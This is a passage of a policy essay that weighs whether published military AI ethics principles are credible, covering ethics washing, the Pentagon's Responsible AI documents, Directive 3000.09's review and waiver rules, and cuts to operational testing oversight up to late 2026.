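They also describe two things that can undo a promise after a state has made it, and both apply to military ethics. First, the gain from cheating may grow. If war raises the value of fielding a drone a month early from 10 to 100, a 25% chance of a penalty of 40 no longer deters anyone, and the penalty would have to rise above 400. Second, the people in charge change. Mark Esper may have been sincere about the American principles in 2020, but that is little evidence of what a Defense Secretary six years later intends to do.

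The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a built-in penalty. If any participant reported a serious breach to the UN Security Council, sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The published AI principles have no automatic penalty, so any penalty for breaking them depends on whether some audience decides to impose one.

### Audiences that might punish a breach

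*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) introduced the theory of audience costs. In Fearon's model, two leaders confront each other in public, and either can attack, raise the stakes or give way at any time. A leader who gives way loses support at home, and loses more the longer the confrontation has lasted. Rivals can therefore treat continued escalation as evidence that a leader is not bluffing, since a leader who was bluffing would want to give way early.

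Historical support for the theory is mixed. Quek quotes Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found "little evidence" that audience costs played a crucial part in any of them. Survey experiments have been more favorable to the theory, including one on promises of restraint that Patell and Guest cite.

Promises about military AI raise further doubts. Voters will punish a breach only if they hear about it and mind it, and a skipped software test is easier to hide than a retreat. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Voters might react differently if untested software killed American soldiers, but then they would be punishing the deaths, and would probably do so even if the Pentagon had published no principles. Congressional committees, allied governments and the engineers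 the Pentagon wants to hire are smaller audiences, but they are more likely to notice a breach and remember the promise.

China's leaders don't face competitive national elections, but party elites and crowds can still punish them. *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss 2013) showed how Beijing can use nationalist protests against foreign countries to send signals. Such protests are politically damaging to suppress and may turn against the government, so allowing them makes it harder for the leadership to back down. Repressing them, by contrast, is a credible signal of reassurance, according to ChinaFile's summary of Weiss's later book, *Powerful Patriots*, because the government uses up political capital at home for the sake of cooperation abroad.

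This mechanism seems unlikely to support China's promises about AI weapons. Nationalist crowds gather over territory and insults, and they want the government to be tougher, so they would probably not protest if the army bought a drone with too little human control. Weiss and Allan Dafoe found, in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), that Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction after explicit threats but approved of vague, empty threats. If promises work in the same way, which nobody has shown, vague principles would win approval at home without provoking disapproval when the government ignored them. China's more important audience is probably the foreign governments that heard its proposals at the UN.

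### Five acts and what they cost

Under CSET's scheme, publishing a list of principles would count as tying hands, but that is right only for clauses that the publishing body could be caught breaking. The Pentagon's clause on switching systems off therefore ties its hands a little, while its clause on "judgment and care" remains cheap talk.

Building a test range is a sunk cost, and maintaining it is an instalment cost. Funding one reveals little about whether a military is sincere about its principles, because an insincere military also needs test ranges to make sure its weapons hit their targets, and its costs are close to those of a sincere one. The public would learn more if the military gave the range's staff the power to reject a system, because only a military that intends to use the results would readily grant that power.

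**Legal commitments.** A statute is more binding than a memorandum because a Secretary can't withdraw it alone. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asks Congress to set a minimum level of human involvement in the use of lethal force. Such a law would make it harder to change the policy openly. It would do less about secret breaches, because a statute doesn't improve detection unless it also funds an inspector or requires reports.

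**Opening records to outsiders** is an instalment cost, because it takes staff time and creates some security risk every year. It comes closest to meeting the condition c_R < B < c_I, because an insincere body bears the same burdens and also exposes its own breaches. It also makes breaches more likely to be detected, so it works as a commitment as well as a signal.

A company that turns down military terms it considers unsafe, as Anthropic did in early 2026, gives up revenue and may lose other business if the customer retaliates. Outsiders can infer more from the refusal when more money is at stake, because an insincere company might give up a small contract for the publicity but is less likely to give up one it needs. A military can do something similar by refusing to buy a promising weapon that failed its tests.

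### Misread signals and secret records

Even an expensive signal is useless if its audience misunderstands it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists context as one difficulty in signaling good intentions, because the same act can mean different things to different observers. A new test range for autonomous drones could reassure an ally that the drones will be safe, while a rival might see only that more drones are coming.

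People misread promises too. The United States has no rule that a human must be "in the loop" for autonomous weapons, as Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Pentagon officials, think-tank researchers and world leaders often refer to one anyway. The Pentagon thus gets credit for a promise it never made, and could later be accused of breaking it.

On 13 April 2018, China's diplomats told the UN's expert group that they wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. On the same day, China's air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, according to CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). The two announcements don't strictly contradict each other, because the diplomats had stressed that the ban would cover only use. The announcements alone don't show whether China was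 acting in bad faith, was hedging against rivals who might not accept a ban, or had failed to coordinate its diplomats and air force.

A military's refusal to publish its test records proves very little, because even a sincere military has a reason to withhold them. The records would show an enemy which conditions its software handles badly. Silence would reveal more if disclosure did no harm. Economists who study disclosure often assume that a sender can withhold information but cannot lie about it, an assumption that Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts with cheap talk. Under that assumption, a body with good test results would publish them if doing so were harmless, and everyone could guess why the others didn't.

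The separating condition suggests that confidential inspection might help. Suppose again that looking responsible is worth 10. If a sincere military would lose 12 in security by publishing its test records, it will stay silent, and outsiders can't distinguish it from an insincere one. If it could instead show the records to an inspector with a security clearance, its loss might fall to 3. An insincere military would still expect to lose perhaps 15 from exposure, so agreeing to the inspection would be informative again. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* treats transparency and security as a trade-off that governments have to manage. The public would still depend on the inspector's word, and would need some reason to believe that the inspector was free to report a failure.

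## The charge of ethics washing

Critics of the technology industry have long suspected that companies publish ethical principles to avoid regulation. They call this ethics washing, after greenwashing. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, traces the term to a May 2018 talk in Cambridge and criticizes companies and governments for treating ethics as the "easy" alternative to law. On one conference panel, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved, and blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

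The charge has four premises:

1. Organisations publish principles when regulation or protest threatens them.
2. Nobody enforces the principles.
3. Practice stays the same.
4. The principles help to hold off binding rules.

Each premise needs its own evidence, because an unenforced code may still change practice, and a code that doesn't change practice may not prevent legislation.

Critics also disagree about whether motive matters. In slides for a European Parliament event, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019) described ethics washing as cultivating ethical debates "in order to" delay, avoid or replace regulation, which makes motive part of the definition. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers working with generative AI, defines ethics washing as a gap between principles and regular practice. A military that had good intentions but failed to put its principles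 into regular practice would be ethics washing under the second definition but not under Metzinger's.

### Pressure before publication

If a body ignored ethics for years and then published principles a few weeks after a scandal or a draft law, the pressure probably contributed to the decision. Internal documents would be better evidence than dates, as would a comparison with similar bodies that faced no pressure and published nothing.

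Even a clear link would not show that the principles are empty, because much of medical ethics grew out of scandals. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, notes that the Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi atrocities, including experiments on people. An American law and report on research ethics in the 1970s followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Doctors and ethics committees still use the rules that resulted.

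### Who can punish a breach

The lack of enforcement is the easiest premise to establish. A reader only has to check whether the military texts name someone who can punish a breach, and none of them do.

Mittelstadt explained why this matters by comparing AI development with medicine. By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published statements on AI ethics, many with principles that resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. But AI development lacked four things that help the medical principles work: a common aim with duties to the patient, a professional history that defines good conduct, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. A negligent doctor can lose a licence or face a malpractice suit, while an engineer expelled from a professional association can still write software.

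Mittelstadt was writing mainly about private companies, and armed forces resemble medicine more than those companies do. Officers belong to an old profession with its own schools, traditions and courts, and the services were testing weapons long before they bought AI. But military courts try people for breaking laws and orders, and it would be hard to base a charge on a general statement about "judgment and care". Armed forces also have no equivalent of the patient. A doctor's first duty is to the patient, while the developer of a targeting system works for the service that bought it, not for the civilians near the target, who would suffer most from an error.

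### Ceremony and daily work

The idea that practice can stay the same behind a new policy is much older than AI ethics. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that many organisations with very different daily work have similar offices, policies and programmes partly because society expects them. These structures make an organisation look rational and modern and help it get money and support, whether or not they help with the work.

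General rules often fit particular jobs badly. If managers enforced them strictly, they would slow the work and produce a public record of every mismatch. So they let the work differ from the formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Goals become vague, and organisations count activity instead of results. For example, hospitals "treat, not cure, patients". Inspection becomes ceremonial, and outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often go along with this because accepting credentials is easier than checking the work.

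If the Pentagon were decoupled in this way, an auditor would find that officials had good data on training courses completed and offices opened, but poor data on how often an operator failed to switch a system off. Peacetime armed forces may be especially prone to decoupling. Meyer and Rowan contrasted organisations that outsiders judge by their output with those they judge by conformity to accepted forms, and nobody can observe in peacetime how well an army's software will perform in a future war.

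Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence and good faith that decoupling produces are "in no way fraudulent", because people who publicly commit themselves to a structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well.

To show that practice stayed the same, a researcher would need to compare it before and after the principles were adopted, or compare people who had a code with people who did not. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, reports an experiment of the second kind, in which some software developers and students were told to consider the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics. Their decisions did not differ discernibly from those of a control group. Munn also describes interviews at five companies developing AI, where every participant agreed that ethics was important and none said that their development work took it into account. GAO's Czyz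 told NPR that Pentagon staff understood the Responsible AI tenets to be important, but these interviews suggest that people can hold that view without applying it in their work.

The experiment tested only a reminder, though, and a military can do much more than that. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that merely having a code made no measurable difference to misconduct, but that codes did make a difference where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. This supports the critics' doubts about principles that are merely published, but contradicts the claim that principles can never work.

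Recent research has added less new evidence than one would expect from the number of papers. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) says there is "little evidence" that ethics frameworks have changed the design of AI systems, but cites Mittelstadt's 2019 paper for this. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025) likewise relies on an earlier survey, in which practitioners reported that guidelines had very little effect.

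*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) presents new data from 454 documents that OpenAI published between 2015 and 2025. Only 16 of the 424 web articles, or 3.8%, contained "ethics" or a related word. In 2024 the articles mentioned ethics seven times and safety 687 times. OpenAI had filed 52 research articles under "Ethics & Safety", but only seven used the word "ethics" in the text. These counts measure the company's vocabulary rather than its behavior, and a company that replaced the word "ethics" with detailed safety tests might be behaving better.

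### Red lines in Brussels

The premise that ethics principles hold off binding rules needs evidence that lawmakers stopped or slowed down because the principles existed. Metzinger's account of the European Commission's expert group on AI comes close to providing it. The group's 52 members spent about nine months writing ethics guidelines, which the Commission published in April 2019. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta count 26 members who represented companies or their lobbying associations, and four who were experts in ethics.

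The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, identifying people by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry members then pushed to delete the term from the whole document. The final version contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". The group had also suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines on time.

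Metzinger was on the losing side of this argument, but Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC also described industry pressure to remove the red lines. Academics applied pressure too, and a section on long-term risks was removed after Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if it stayed. Metzinger still saw some value in the guidelines. An op-ed quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* calls them "deliberately vague" but also the best in the world on the subject.

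The guidelines didn't prevent legislation. In 2024 the EU adopted its AI Act, which bans social scoring and restricts facial recognition by police in public places. The guidelines may have delayed the act, but a pause of several months explains only a small part of the five years between them. The act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so the red line on autonomous weapons never became law.

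### In defence of guidelines

Some philosophers think the critics have gone too far. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that ethics washing is growing, but warns that the backlash trivialises ethics by equating it with ethics boards and self-regulation schemes. Even if a company's ethics board is powerless and deserves distrust, it still makes sense to ask whether the company's product is right or wrong. Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, interviewed people from industry, activism and academia and found considerable differences in how firms used ethics, which makes a blanket charge hard to sustain.

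Defenders of guidelines accuse Munn of picking the worst examples. Some guidelines are much more specific than slogans, and one set translates seven principles into more than 70 requirements. Defenders add that an abstract principle can be useful when no single measure captures a value, as with the Pentagon's promise to reduce bias.

Suppose that software looks for military vehicles in two towns, each with 1,000 vehicles. In the first town 500 are military, and in the second 100. In both, the software finds 80% of the military vehicles, and 80% of its alerts are correct. But it wrongly flags 100 of the 500 civilian vehicles in the first town, or 20%, and only 20 of the 900 in the second, or about 2%. As long as the towns differ and the software flags any civilian vehicles, no adjustment can make all three rates the same in both towns. Someone has to choose which rates to equalize, and a good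 guideline would require the developer to make that choice openly, but the Pentagon's clause on bias does not require this.

Defenders respond to the lack of penalties by saying that enforcement is a separate job, which regulators or standards bodies can take on later. Guidelines can become firmer in this way. Manufacturers of many products certify for themselves that they meet European safety rules before adding the CE mark, but authorities have the legal power to take a falsely marked product off the market. The complaint about enforcement stands until someone provides the same backing for the military principles.

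### Holding hypocrites to their words

A public promise can also constrain an organization that made it insincerely. *The Community Trap* (Schimmelfennig, 2001) asks why the European Union opened membership talks with Central and Eastern European countries in 1998 when opponents of enlargement had more bargaining power than its supporters. For decades, the members had said that their community was open to all of Europe's liberal democracies. Supporters of enlargement quoted these statements back at the opponents, who could not reject the argument without discrediting what they had said before. Schimmelfennig calls this use of shared values to win an argument rhetorical action, and the opponents' position is known as rhetorical entrapment.

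Later research suggests the theory has limits. Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024), in *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, found strong support for it but cautioned that populist competition and the crisis of the liberal order call for more care in judging when it applies. According to The Loop's *The geopolitical turn in enlargement discourse*, the trap strengthens the commitment of those who already favoured enlargement in the debate about admitting Ukraine, but does not convert sceptics.

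For military AI, entrapment requires a commitment that rules something out and an audience that the military has to answer. If a senator asks for a drone's test records, the Pentagon can't easily reply that it doesn't believe in testing, because it promised testing in 2020. But it can simply say yes if asked whether an analyst used "appropriate levels of judgment". At the UN, other delegations can likewise quote Chinese diplomats' demand that people be able to suspend a weapon "at any time", but few people inside China could safely ask the army whether it meets that demand.

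### Project Maven and the Defense Innovation Board

The Pentagon's principles followed a protest by Google employees. In 2018, thousands of them signed a letter objecting to the company's work on Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition project, and in June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. The Defense Innovation Board published its recommendations in October 2019, after a 15-month study. If the study ended that month, it started around July 2018, the month after Google's decision. Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* also presents years of protest by technology workers as background to the Pentagon's adoption of the principles. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Joint AI Center, had complained of "grave misconceptions" about the Pentagon's intentions.

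The dates fit the charge, but they also fit a study done to meet a legal mandate. In its defence authorisation act for 2019, Congress required the centre's director to work with other officials on ethical and legal policies for AI. According to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, the supporting document for its recommendations, the study served that mandate. Congress may have been reacting to the protest too, so the timing alone cannot show which pressure mattered more.

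The board openly stated what it hoped to gain. It wanted people inside the Pentagon to trust AI enough to adopt it, and the public to trust the Pentagon's use of it "without decreasing the need to innovate". It thought the Pentagon's relations with universities and companies, whose engineers the Pentagon needed, had weakened over thirty years, and it wanted to repair those relations. It also hoped that democracies would set the norms for military AI before authoritarian states did.

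The board consulted extensively, holding two public listening sessions, three sessions with AI experts and two practical exercises with Pentagon leaders and staff. A working group that included representatives of partner countries met 13 times, and the board interviewed dozens of people, including human rights experts. When adopted, the Pentagon's principles met some of the six minimum criteria Wagner proposed for telling serious commitments from "thin" ones.

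| Wagner's criterion | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Early and regular participation by all relevant outsiders | Partly | The board consulted widely while drafting, but the principles did not provide for further consultation |
| Independent outside oversight | No | The principles created none, although GAO could already audit the Pentagon |
| Openness about why decisions were made | Partly | The board published its reasons, but officials would not say who was leading implementation |
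| A stable and justified list of standards | Yes | The board explained each of the five, and the Pentagon reaffirmed them in 2021 |
| Ethics does not replace rights | Yes | The Pentagon based the principles on the Constitution and the law of war |
| A clear statement of how the commitments relate to law | Partly | The Pentagon named the legal sources, but not what happens in a conflict |

Comparing drafts, as Metzinger did in Brussels, also shows what the Pentagon changed. The board recommended that people remain responsible for the "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of AI systems. The version that Esper adopted four months later omitted "outcomes". It also omitted the board's reference to "escalatory" behaviour in the clause on switching systems off. The Pentagon may have had legal reasons for avoiding an open-ended responsibility for outcomes, but removing the word weakened what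 was already the weakest clause. The Pentagon did strengthen the wording in one respect, replacing the board's "should", which had presented the list as a goal, with "will".

The lack of enforcement was deliberate, at least at first. Shanahan told reporters that the Pentagon was considering "non-obligatory language in contracts", which would ask companies how they planned to follow the principles, and added, "I'm not suggesting enforcement at the beginning of it." Officials at the same briefing promised not to field any system that fell short of the principles. That promise was stronger than anything in the five clauses, but it gave no outsider the power to block a system.

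The premise about holding off regulation fits the Pentagon least well. Its immediate problem in 2018 was that engineers might refuse to work for it, and principles could help with that whether or not anyone was planning a law. Lawmakers have since built on its published policy, and the Senate committee's draft bill of June 2026 takes its central requirement from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The charge is more plausible at the UN, where American diplomats helped to remove the word "reliable" from a draft that could lead to a treaty. To prove it, a critic would need to show that the diplomats had cited the Pentagon's voluntary principles as an argument against binding ones.

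### Why wanting trust is not proof of bad faith

A hospital may publish its infection rates to attract patients and also work hard to reduce infections. The Pentagon, likewise, may want both to look responsible and to be responsible. Sincere and insincere militaries both gain from public trust, so seeking it reveals little about a military's sincerity. Better evidence of insincerity would be an internal memo admitting that nobody intended to carry out the principles, or a decision to give the work no staff or money.

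It also matters whose trust the Pentagon wants, because some audiences can see much more than others. Soldiers who use a detection system every day will notice if it mistakes tractors for missile launchers, and may stop using it. To win their trust, the Pentagon has to make the software reliable. Good records and a working off switch will also help. Engineers at a contractor may see the code but seldom learn how a unit uses it. The public sees little beyond the announcement, so the Pentagon could win the public's trust without changing any software.

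Soldiers' trust in a reliable system can weaken the human judgment that the Pentagon promises in its first principle. An operator who has watched the system identify a hundred targets correctly may approve the next one without checking it.

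## The Pentagon's rules, offices and tests

The 2020 memorandum gave the Pentagon five principles but no procedure for applying them to a weapon. Suppose a manager is developing a drone that hunts for enemy radars and cannot be recalled. The principle that operators should be able to shut a system off will change this drone only if a later document requires the manager to carry out a specific task and someone else notices if the manager skips it.

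### From memorandum to toolkit

The memorandum is an order from the Secretary, so it binds the whole Pentagon, but it gives the manager nothing specific to do. The manager's superiors could notice a breach, although they would have to decide for themselves what counts as one.

The second memorandum, from May 2021, set out the six Responsible AI tenets: governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements validation, a responsible AI ecosystem, and the AI workforce. These are areas of work for the senior officials who received the memorandum, not standards for weapons. Requirements validation comes closest to the manager's job, because it means writing responsible AI into the list of things a new system must do. A breach of the tenets would be a failure such as not setting up an office or not teaching a course, which other officials and GAO could notice.

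The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of June 2022 is easier to check. Each of its 64 lines of effort has an owner, whom an auditor can ask whether the work is finished. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported from GAO's review that 29 were still unfinished in April 2026. The services and agencies have to find their own staff and money for their share. According to GAO, one of the first lines they completed was to name or hire people to lead the rest. But completing a line of effort usually shows only that a tool, a course or a policy exists.

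In November 2023 the chief AI office published the Responsible AI Toolkit. It guides a project team through a series of assessments, from defining the system's purpose to monitoring it in service, and suggests software and documents for each stage. An engineer could apply it to the radar drone right away. But the toolkit is voluntary, so a manager can ignore it without breaking any rule, and probably nobody outside the team would find out. If the team does use it, an auditor can later review the completed assessments.

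The documents become less binding as they become more useful to an engineer. They range from the Secretary's memorandum, which has authority but no detail, to the detailed toolkit, which no one is required to follow.

### The chief AI office and its new name

The Chief Digital and AI Office replaced the Joint AI Center in 2022 and took over main responsibility for the principles. Officials told GAO that the office's Responsible AI Division was supposed to speed up AI adoption by building trust through testing, assessment and monitoring. It was also supposed to streamline "policy/regulatory barriers". These two jobs can conflict. If the drone's stop command fails in trials, the division would have reason both to ask for more tests and to question whether they are necessary. In February 2026 the division had filled three of its ten posts.

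Until August 2025, the head of the AI office reported to the Deputy Secretary. The Pentagon then placed the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose main work is developing new technology. The move could help, because this under secretary also oversees the tests engineers run during development and could build the principles into them. But a warning from the AI office now has to pass through another official before it reaches the Deputy Secretary.

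On 13 November 2026, the Pentagon announced that it was renaming its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) the Super Intelligence Office. Existing programmes, requests for bids and partnerships were to continue "uninterrupted", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The new name changed no rules, so the duties that Pentagon directives give to the chief AI officer passed to the renamed office.

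It is less clear who performs them. The announcement described an office that delivers tools "at speed and scale", and Pentagon spokespersons did not tell Vincent how it is currently structured, so outsiders can't tell whether the Responsible AI Division still exists. A former military official told Vincent that without transparency there was "a real risk of AI being misused or misapplied".

### Directive 3000.09

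The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive binds every part of the Pentagon and covers the design, purchase, testing and use of these weapons. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), quotes the five ethical principles in full and requires any AI in these weapons to be consistent with them. The radar drone's manager therefore has to follow the principles under this firmer, standing rule as well as under a general memorandum.

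The directive also instructs the chief AI officer and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements", and it makes minimum thresholds of risk and reliability a research priority. These requirements and thresholds would fill the largest gap in the principles, but the directive contains no thresholds and sets no date for them.

**Which weapons need a review.** The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". Senior officials must review and approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. A semi-autonomous weapon, which is supposed to attack only targets that an operator has selected, doesn't need this review. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a given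 model. The radar drone needs the review because "enemy radars" is a type of target. If an operator sends the same drone against one known radar site, it counts as semi-autonomous.

Some autonomous weapons are exempt:

- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, under the same two conditions
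- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

The directive doesn't apply to cyber tools, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. Software that only points out possible targets to an analyst, as Maven does, presumably falls outside it too, even if a strike soon follows.

Once officials have approved a weapon, an updated version needs a new review only if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what they approved. Engineers may retrain a drone's recognition software every few weeks. Each time, the military service that owns the drone makes the first judgment about whether the change is substantial, because that service submits weapons for review.

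Three officials review each weapon before development, and three review it again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third reviewer is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and the AI office supports them, and all its members must be federal employees or serving military personnel. The reviewers are independent of the weapon's manager but not of the Pentagon, so even a strict review would not be verification in the arms-control sense.

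Before development, the reviewers mostly examine designs and plans. The design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and take account of risks to people and things that are not targets. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. The project also needs plans for testing and for following the ethical principles, as well as a preliminary legal review.

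Before a weapon is fielded, reviewers check that the training and controls "have been demonstrated" to allow human judgment. Tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off, and someone must be monitoring for changes that could cause failures. The standard for the ethical principles is weaker, because reviewers have to verify only that the use of AI "will be consistent" with them, a prediction they can make without any test results.

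The radar drone might pass. A timer that ended its search after thirty minutes might satisfy the requirement about time and area. The drone would also need a procedure for switching off its functions, but the directive doesn't specify whether that procedure has to work after launch. The governable principle is clearer here because it refers to deactivating "deployed systems".

**Who can waive the review.** Any of the four officials who take part in reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary to waive a review in "cases of urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for keeping waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous, although it welcomed some added design constraints and review requirements. The waiver clause covers only the senior review, not the separate duties to test the weapon and check its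 legality. But those duties are also partly internal rules, and a January 2026 strategy allows a new board to waive internal rules that no statute requires.

The directive is public, but it doesn't require anyone to publish requests, approvals, refusals or waivers. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, confirmed shortly before the 2023 revision that this was still true, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that October that the Pentagon was staying quiet about reviews under the new version.

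For about ten years, the Pentagon never used its most demanding check on autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review, or any that did had received a waiver. Managers may also have designed their weapons so that an operator selected the targets, to avoid the review. In that case, the directive would have constrained them without leaving any public trace. Horowitz argued that the policy had succeeded in setting a strong commitment to human judgment, which would fit this explanation but also a decade in which nobody wanted to build a weapon that would trigger the review.

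The directive calls for programmes to document any decision that a weapon is exempt from review, once before development and again before fielding. These records could help to settle the question, because they would show an inspector how managers had classified borderline cases.

### The dispute over definitions

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select and engage targets by itself, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to" engage only what an operator has selected. A drone with software for both modes meets both definitions. If the Pentagon intends to use the drone only in its semi-autonomous mode, the directive requires no senior review, but commanders may not use it in any other way without approval.

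Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly fly a whole mission alone, though its maker says an operator approves each attack. If the Pentagon classified such a drone by its intended use, the senior reviewers might never examine the autonomous mode. A commander whose radio links were failing could then badly want to use that mode, and only an order would forbid it. In July 2026 Just Security called the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap, but argued for updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

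The directive tests for intention with good reason. Many older missiles home in on whatever their seeker finds after launch, so in a narrow sense they "can" hit something nobody chose. The directive treats them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker turns on. Under a strict capability test, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials would have to review these familiar weapons. Still, an outsider can examine a capability more easily than an intention, and exempting a list of older missiles from a capability test would probably solve most of the problem.

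The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" causes a different kind of confusion. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service interprets it as human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not as manual control of each attack. Some officers have understood it differently. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against small drones, said that Pentagon policy required a human "within the decision cycle". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he "is simply wrong". Pelini thought the rule was stricter than it was, but an officer could as easily think it looser.

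Even the directive's definition of safety is open to interpretation. It requires designers to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but it doesn't specify a level. If the drone struck a civilian weather radar once in 200 missions, the manager and a critic could both cite this wording to support opposite conclusions about whether the drone complied.

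### The directive in late 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so outsiders still have to use the 2023 text. The Pentagon could have revised the directive without publishing it.

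The order could lead to a stronger or weaker directive. It calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a senior review might count as one. But it also requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This is close to the Pentagon's own principle of governable AI. The order also gives the Pentagon 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, which could supply some of the missing thresholds.

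In introducing an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz, the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the order places accountability in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. Commanders have much better access to evidence than a regulator would. But they also have missions to complete, and they might lose a useful drone if they reported that it broke the rules.

### Operational testing

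Engineers first test a weapon to see whether it meets its specifications. In operational testing, ordinary troops then use it under realistic conditions, often against people playing the enemy, who might jam the radar drone's radio link. The 2023 directive requires both kinds of testing for all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those that need no senior review. Later software changes also need appropriate tests.

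To be 95% confident that a stop command fails less than once in 100 attempts, testers need about 300 attempts without a failure (0.99^299 ≈ 0.05). If an update changes how the drone processes commands, they may have to start again.

The services run most of these tests, although they also want the weapons. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to provide an independent view. The director approves test plans for the largest programmes and judges whether the tests were adequate. By law, such a programme can't go into full production until the director has reported to the Secretary and Congress. A bad report does not stop production, but Congress hears about the problem from someone outside the programme. Many drones cost too little to come under this law, unless the director chooses to oversee them.

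In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive) and ended its contractor support. The Pentagon said that an internal review had found redundant work, that much of the office's work was not required by law, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The office kept the same legal duties and its many tasks under the directive, which include setting standards for testing autonomous weapons and for collecting data after fielding. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

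The services still have their own test organisations, but half as many people now decide whether those organisations' tests of AI are good enough, at a time when the Pentagon wants to field AI faster. Although removing duplicate work need not weaken a check, these cuts weaken the check on reliability more than any change to the principle's wording could.

The testing rules also suit AI poorly. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared them with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test repeatedly, use digital models of the product and keep asking users for feedback. The rules for buying software and urgently needed equipment included some of these practices, but the rules for the two routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not. Repeated testing matters especially for AI because a drone that passed its test in March may be running a different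 model by June. The Pentagon and the services agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. All 13 were still open in March 2026.

### Inspectors general and GAO

A statute protects the Pentagon's inspector general, who can demand records and take confidential complaints from staff. An engineer who knew that the drone's test results were false could report them to someone outside the programme. The Secretary can block an inquiry to protect national security, but has to explain the decision to Congress. The directive gives the inspector general no part in senior reviews, so the office would have to start an inquiry itself.

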